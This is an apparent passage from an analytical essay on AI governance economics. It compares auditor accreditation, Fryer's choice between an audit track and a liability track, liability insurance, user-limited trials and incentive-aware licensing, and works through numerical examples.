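Audits also go out of date because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that findings should lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true, and that new releases and serious incidents should trigger further reviews. The accord sets dates for hiring an auditor but not for repeating the audit.

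### The case for accredited auditors

Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, points out that two developers could meet the same commitment in the accord with audits of very different rigour. She wants minimum qualifications for auditors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of auditors' work. She also wants reports to explain what the auditor left out, so that customers don't mistake a narrow test for an endorsement of the whole system.

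Desai's article discloses that Schellman sells accredited AI audits. Stricter entry requirements would probably bring the firm business and exclude some competitors, including small research groups that may understand the models better. But Desai acknowledges that accountants and technical evaluators have different skills and that audits need both. She also warns against making audits too expensive for smaller developers.

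Desai's diagnosis is right, but the Gujarat experiment is a reason not to rely on accreditation. Auditors there had to hold certificates and relevant degrees, yet they falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The regulator hardly supervised them, so the experiment doesn't show that accreditation would fail if somebody checked the work properly. Of Desai's four proposals, independent review is the most similar to the repeat checks in Gujarat and is probably the most valuable. None of the four would stop a developer from choosing and paying its own auditor.

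The six signatories could change that without waiting for a law by paying into a common fund and letting an independent body assign each of them an auditor from an approved list. Purely random assignment might not suit a field with few qualified evaluators, some of whom have recently worked for the companies they would inspect, so the body could exclude anyone with a conflict of interest and then draw lots among the rest. It could also make each appointment last several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for markets where auditors take a long time to learn a client's business. Developers should not be able to end an appointment early.

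## Letting developers choose between audit and liability

The White House accord calls for outside audits of all six companies, so nobody can learn much about a company just from its having one. A regulator could instead offer developers two sets of rules and let each pick one. If one set is cheaper for safe developers and the other is cheaper for risky ones, each developer's choice shows whether it is safe or risky.

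Economists call this screening. Car insurers do it when they sell a cheap policy that leaves the driver to pay for small accidents, alongside a more expensive one that covers everything. Drivers who expect few accidents tend to buy the cheap policy, so the insurer learns about drivers' risk from the policies they choose. In screening, the side that lacks the information moves first by designing the options, whereas workers in Spence's model had to find their own way to prove their ability.

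### Fryer's two tracks

In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, a March 2026 article for the *Wall Street Journal*, Harvard economist Roland Fryer proposed letting AI developers choose between two tracks. On the audit track, a developer would face light rules but give a certified auditor full access. On the liability track, it would disclose nothing but would be strictly liable for any harm it caused, so it would have to pay damages equal to the full cost to society even if it had been careful.

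Fryer complains that existing laws, including New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, burden every company alike and produce paperwork without information. This criticism fits New York City's hiring audits fairly well, but it is too harsh on California's safety frameworks, which at least contained specific promises for the Midas Project to check.

Fryer also reports that companies he works with have dropped hiring software that produced more meritocratic results than human judgement alone, because they feared the legal consequences. A few companies' experience can't show how common this is. This fear is also a problem for his own proposal, because the liability track relies on it. For employers to keep using good software, the audit track would have to be cheap and protect them from most claims.

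### The menu in numbers

Suppose an AI accident costs society $1 billion. A safe developer has a 0.4% chance of causing one each year and a risky developer 2%, so their expected annual liabilities are $4 million and $20 million. The audit track costs $2 million a year and frees a developer from liability, but a risky developer pays a $50 million fine if the auditor catches it. The table shows what each developer should expect to pay per year.

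| Developer | Audit track, 60% detection | Audit track, 30% detection | Liability track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Risky | 32 | 17 | 20 |

If the auditor catches 60% of risky developers, safe developers choose the audit and risky ones choose liability. The regulator can then tell them apart without inspecting anyone on the liability track. If the auditor catches only 30%, risky developers choose the audit too, so the regulator can no longer tell the two types apart by their choice. Risky developers switch tracks at a detection rate of 36%, where they would pay 20 on either one.

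The auditor must also rarely flag safe developers by mistake. If a safe developer has more than a 4% chance of being wrongly fined, the audit's expected cost to it exceeds 4 and it prefers liability. The auditor has to be at least nine times as likely to flag a risky developer as a safe one, whatever the size of the fine.

Higher damages can make things worse by leading risky developers to choose the audit to avoid liability. If the same accident cost 2,000, a risky developer would expect to pay 40 on the liability track and would choose the audit unless the auditor caught at least 76% of risky developers. A regulator that raised damages would therefore have to raise the fine as well.

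Freeing audited developers from liability has another drawback. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that a legal shield encourages a developer to do only what earns the shield. Suppose a safe developer could halve its risk by spending 1. It would do so on the liability track, where this would save it 2 a year, but on the audit track it would save nothing.

Both problems become smaller if audited developers stay liable for part of the harm. With a 20% share, the audit track costs a safe developer 2.8, still less than 4. At 30% detection it costs a risky developer 21, now more than 20, so the two types separate even with the weaker auditor. Any share between 15% and 50% separates them. A 20% share wouldn't be enough to make the safe developer spend the extra 1 to halve its risk, but a share above half would make it leave the audit track.

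### What customers can learn without disclosure

A developer on the liability track doesn't have to publish anything, but may still want customers to know that it is safe. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2006) analyses a company whose customers can't see how safe its product is. The company can either pay to disclose the product's safety or stay silent and let customers infer it from the price.

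Liability changes what each sale costs the company. Suppose a safe product costs $10 to make and causes $1 of harm on average, while an unsafe one costs $6 and causes $8 of harm. Without liability, the safe product costs the company more to sell ($10 against $6), but with full liability it costs less ($11 against $14). A low price could then be a sign of safety, because the maker of the unsafe product would lose money on the extra customers a low price attracts.

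Daughety and Reinganum find that a company with a safe product sometimes makes the wrong choice for society between disclosing its safety and signaling it through price. It sometimes relies on price when disclosure would be better if safer products cost more to sell, and sometimes pays for disclosure when price would be enough if they cost less. Whether mandatory disclosure is better than relying on liability therefore depends on how much liability companies already face. A few customers who assume that every product is safe raise profits for both safe and unsafe products and make voluntary disclosure less attractive.

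The model covers harm to the customer, who has a reason to care about it, but many of the worst AI accidents would hurt people who never bought anything from the developer. The public could then learn much less from prices.

### When the developer can't pay

Fryer's liability track works only if developers can pay for the harm they cause. Suppose neither developer in the example could pay more than 100. Expected liability falls to 0.4 for the safe developer and 2 for the risky one. The audit costs at least 2, so both choose liability and their choices don't distinguish them. Victims would also recover at most a tenth of their losses.

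A safe developer would prefer the audit only if an accident could cost it more than 500. The largest AI companies could pay far more than that, but they could also do far more damage. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion and thinks an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more. A developer worth $1 trillion could pay about 6% of $16 trillion.

Weil would make developers carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk loses money, so it has a better reason to examine that risk closely than an auditor who depends on the developer for fees. He points to Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing company, which began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers who needed to know whether electrical equipment was safe.

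Insurance would fit well with the menu. Suppose half of all developers are risky, detection is 60%, and developers on the liability track must insure against the full 1,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge everyone at least 12. Safe developers leave for the audit track, which costs them 2, and risky ones stay because an audit would cost them 32. The insurer soon learns that its remaining customers are risky and raises the premium to 20. Adverse selection usually harms insurance markets, but here it would help the regulator separate safe developers from risky ones.

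Insurers may not want to cover AI liability, though. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, but that insurers are excluding more of them as losses mount. It treats catastrophic risks as a separate problem and favours strict but limited liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. In the example, such a limit would have to stay above 500, or safe developers would abandon the audit.

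Weil accepts that insurers can't cover the largest disasters either. An insurer that such a disaster would bankrupt anyway has no more reason than an auditor to worry about it. Among other remedies, he proposes that all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any of them causes, as American nuclear operators do. This would make more money available to victims, but it would make the menu worse at separating safe developers from risky ones. If ten developers, half of them risky, split all damages equally, each would expect to pay 12 a year, so the liability track would cost safe and risky developers the same.

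His proposal that courts award punitive damages when a developer narrowly avoids a disaster would preserve the difference. Suppose these near misses are 20 times as common as disasters, so that a safe developer has an 8% chance of one each year and a risky developer 40%. Damages of 50 per near miss would bring expected costs back to 4 and 20, even if neither developer could pay more than 100. Developers would then have a strong reason to hide near misses, so the scheme would need better incident reporting than California has.

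### Developers who misjudge their own risk

The menu also assumes that developers know how dangerous their systems are. A start-up may still be learning how its system behaves, and even a large developer can't be sure what a new model will do.

In the example, a developer prefers the audit if it thinks its yearly chance of an accident is above 0.2% and expects to pass. A risky developer that wrongly believes its chance is 0.4% will choose the audit, where the auditor may catch the mistake. If it instead believes its chance is 0.1%, it will expect to pay only 1 in damages and choose liability. The liability track would then include both developers that know they are risky and those most confident that they aren't.

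*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models this kind of overconfidence. A developer can release an AI system to everyone or first try it on a limited group, which may reveal how harmful it is. Harm to society grows with the number of users. The developer bears little or none of that harm and is at least as optimistic as the regulator.

If the developer and the regulator agreed about the risks, making the developer pay for the harm would lead it to the right decision. An optimistic developer expects to pay less than it will, so it releases too widely. The regulator could correct for this by taxing optimists more, but it can't observe what developers believe, and optimists would pretend to be pessimists.

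Guerreiro and colleagues find that a limit on the number of users works better. The regulator allows a trial of a certain size, then approves the system or orders its withdrawal based on the results. Every developer in the model wants at least as many users as the regulator would allow, so they all run a trial of exactly the permitted size, and the regulator doesn't need to know who is optimistic. The trial produces information that neither side had before, but it doesn't sort developers into types.

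This result depends on the regulator estimating the risk correctly. The model measures outcomes by that estimate, so a regulator that overestimated the risk would appear to decide well when it blocked useful systems. The model also assumes that the developer can withdraw a system after the trial, which is impossible once anyone can download the weights. In that case the regulator can only permit or forbid the release.

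Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles have also changed their conclusion. In an earlier version of the paper (2023), they found that neither approval nor mandatory testing was enough, and that mandatory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap. In the new version, they still find that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators and the two sides mostly agree. Fryer's menu therefore seems better suited to hiring software, whose selection rates an employer can measure, than to a new model whose dangers nobody yet understands.

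### Licences that depend on test results

A regulator could also offer more than two options. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a menu of licences for AI systems. A company pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence. The better its system performs in tests, the more the licence lets the company earn, up to a maximum. The regulator sees only the system's behaviour, not its code or training data.

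The regulator wants applying for a licence to be worth more than the fee only for compliant companies. Test results involve luck, so the value of applying is what a licence would earn multiplied by the chance of passing. Suppose the fee is 1 million, a licence earns 100 million, and the test wrongly passes 5% of bad systems. Applying is then worth 5 million on average to a company with a bad system, so such companies will apply in large numbers. To deter them, the regulator has to raise the fee to at least 5 million or reduce wrongful passes to 1% or less. But if the test is too strict, good systems will rarely pass either, and their makers won't apply.

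A longer series of tests can distinguish compliant companies from non-compliant ones more sharply. Suppose a system must answer more than 90% of questions correctly, and the company chooses a licence that starts at the value of the entry fee. Each correct answer raises the licence's value by 5%, and each wrong answer cuts it by 45%. If the system is right 90% of the time, the company breaks even on average. If it is right 95% of the time, the licence gains an average of 2.5% per question, and if it is right 80% of the time, the licence loses an average of 5%. Only a company whose system meets the requirement should therefore want this licence.

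A company's evidence distribution is the probability of each possible test result. Singh and colleagues prove that a menu can keep out all the non-compliant companies and no others in just one case, when the distributions that break the rules form a closed, convex set. "Convex" means that any random mixture of non-compliant distributions is also non-compliant. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, so a rule can require "more than 90%" but not "at least 90%".

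The first condition is needed because any licence that keeps out two bad systems also keeps out a random mixture of them. Suppose the entry fee is 10 and a licence is worth an average of 8 to a company using one bad system and 10 to a company using the other. A company that switched between the two at random would earn between 8 and 10 on average, which is no more than the fee. If the rules count that mixture as compliant, the regulator must either turn away a compliant company or offer a licence that is profitable for companies using at least one of the bad systems.

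Conversely, if the non-compliant set is closed and convex, then for every compliant company the regulator can design a licence worth more than the fee to that company and no more than the fee to any non-compliant one.

### Why checklists fail

Many regulations are checklists, and checklists usually break the convexity condition. Suppose a system must score above 0.5 on each of two tests. One model scores 0.2 and 0.9, and another scores 0.9 and 0.2, so each fails one test. If a company picks one of the two models at random to answer each request, it averages 0.55 on each test and passes without improving either model.

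Whether this is cheating depends on what the tests are for. If they measure accuracy for two groups of customers, both groups do get the right answer 55% of the time. But if they measure how often a model refuses to help with two kinds of attack, an attacker can keep asking until the weaker model answers.

The regulator could reject any scores that a mixture of failing models could achieve, but this would exclude some good systems. Models that score 0.5 and 1 on the two tests, or 1 and 0.5, narrowly fail, and an even mixture of them scores 0.75 on both. So the regulator would have to reject an honest company whose only model scored 0.7 on both. It could instead require an average above 0.55, which would exclude the two models in the original example and any mixture of them. But a model that scored 0.25 and 0.9 would then pass despite doing badly on the first test.

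The problem arises partly because the regulator in this theory can't look inside the system. An auditor with full access, like one on Fryer's audit track, could see that a company was switching between two models and test each separately.

### Experiments with the licences

Singh and colleagues tested their ideas in three computer experiments. In the first, there were three possible outcomes, and the regulator prohibited producing them 35%, 35% and 30% of the time, in any of the three possible orders. A company that mixed these three prohibited patterns equally produced each outcome a third of the time. The company got a licence when the regulator compared its results with each prohibited pattern separately, but when the regulator also tested against mixtures, it offered no profitable licence and the company stayed out.

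The second experiment used image-recognition models trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water, so a model could do well by looking at the background. The researchers trained one model in the ordinary way and another with a method that reduced its reliance on the background. The entry fee was 15, and a licence could be worth at most 250. After 300 samples used to set up the test, the better model's licence grew to 250, while the ordinary model's never recovered the fee. Nearly all the difference came from hard pictures, such as waterbirds on land.

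In the third, the regulator required a gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions below 60 percentage points, and simulated companies could bet on their own fairness. The test was safe but too strict, because it compared pairs of individual decisions, which differ more often than the group averages do. A company with a real gap of 50 points measured 58 on average. Companies with gaps of 45 points or less took the bet, but those near 50 tended to decline it even though they complied. By the same arithmetic, a company with a gap between about 53 and 60 points would lose money on average however many decisions the regulator examined.

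The experiments show that the licences can work as designed, but no real company had to decide whether to apply. The theory assumes that companies know their own evidence distribution and care only about average earnings. An overconfident developer might buy a licence it was likely to lose money on. Singh and colleagues also warn that entry fees could favour large companies, and that a regulator could apply the method rigorously to the wrong requirement.

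### Private regulators and legal shields

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) would instead let developers choose their regulator. The government would set target outcomes, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private organisations to achieve them. Every company covered by the law would have to hire one of these private regulators, but could switch later. The regulator could write rules, demand data, impose fines or build software to monitor the company. Clark works at Anthropic, which such regulators would presumably oversee.

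Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to invest in technical methods that governments are unlikely to develop. They want these regulators to compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protect the public, so a regulator that missed the government's targets would lose its licence. If this worked, a developer's choice of regulator would reveal little about how safe the developer is, since every regulator would enforce the same outcomes. If the government failed to police the licences, careless developers would look for the most lenient regulator, just as they might look for a lenient auditor if they were paying for the audit. Weil doubts that a government without the expertise to regulate AI directly could supervise private regulators well enough to prevent this.

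The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, also relies on private organisations. Its sponsors, who included two Republicans and two Democrats, introduced it in July 2026, and it went to two House committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A federal official would license and oversee "independent verification organizations" (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), and Weil explains that the largest developers would have to hire one to audit how they manage risk. The bill gives these developers no alternative to an audit, so it would not screen them.

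A proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball is closer to Fryer's menu. As *Liability for Misuse of Models* describes it, developers could opt in to yearly audits by licensed private bodies. Those that passed would be protected from lawsuits over harm from other people's misuse of their models. The rest would face ordinary law, under which victims usually have to prove that the developer was careless. In the worked example, if victims proved carelessness only 40% of the time, expected liability would fall to 1.6 for a safe developer and 8 for a risky one. Neither would then pay 2 for an audit.

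California considered a similar exchange in SB 813, which failed in 2026. Connecticut has passed a weaker version as a pilot, under which the state can approve up to five verification organisations. Weil reports that their certificates will help companies in court without protecting them completely. This resembles the menu in which audited developers stay liable for a share of the harm, and it gives companies some reason to reduce risks that the certificate doesn't cover. But a missing certificate will be hard to interpret if companies can also skip certification because they expect few lawsuits.
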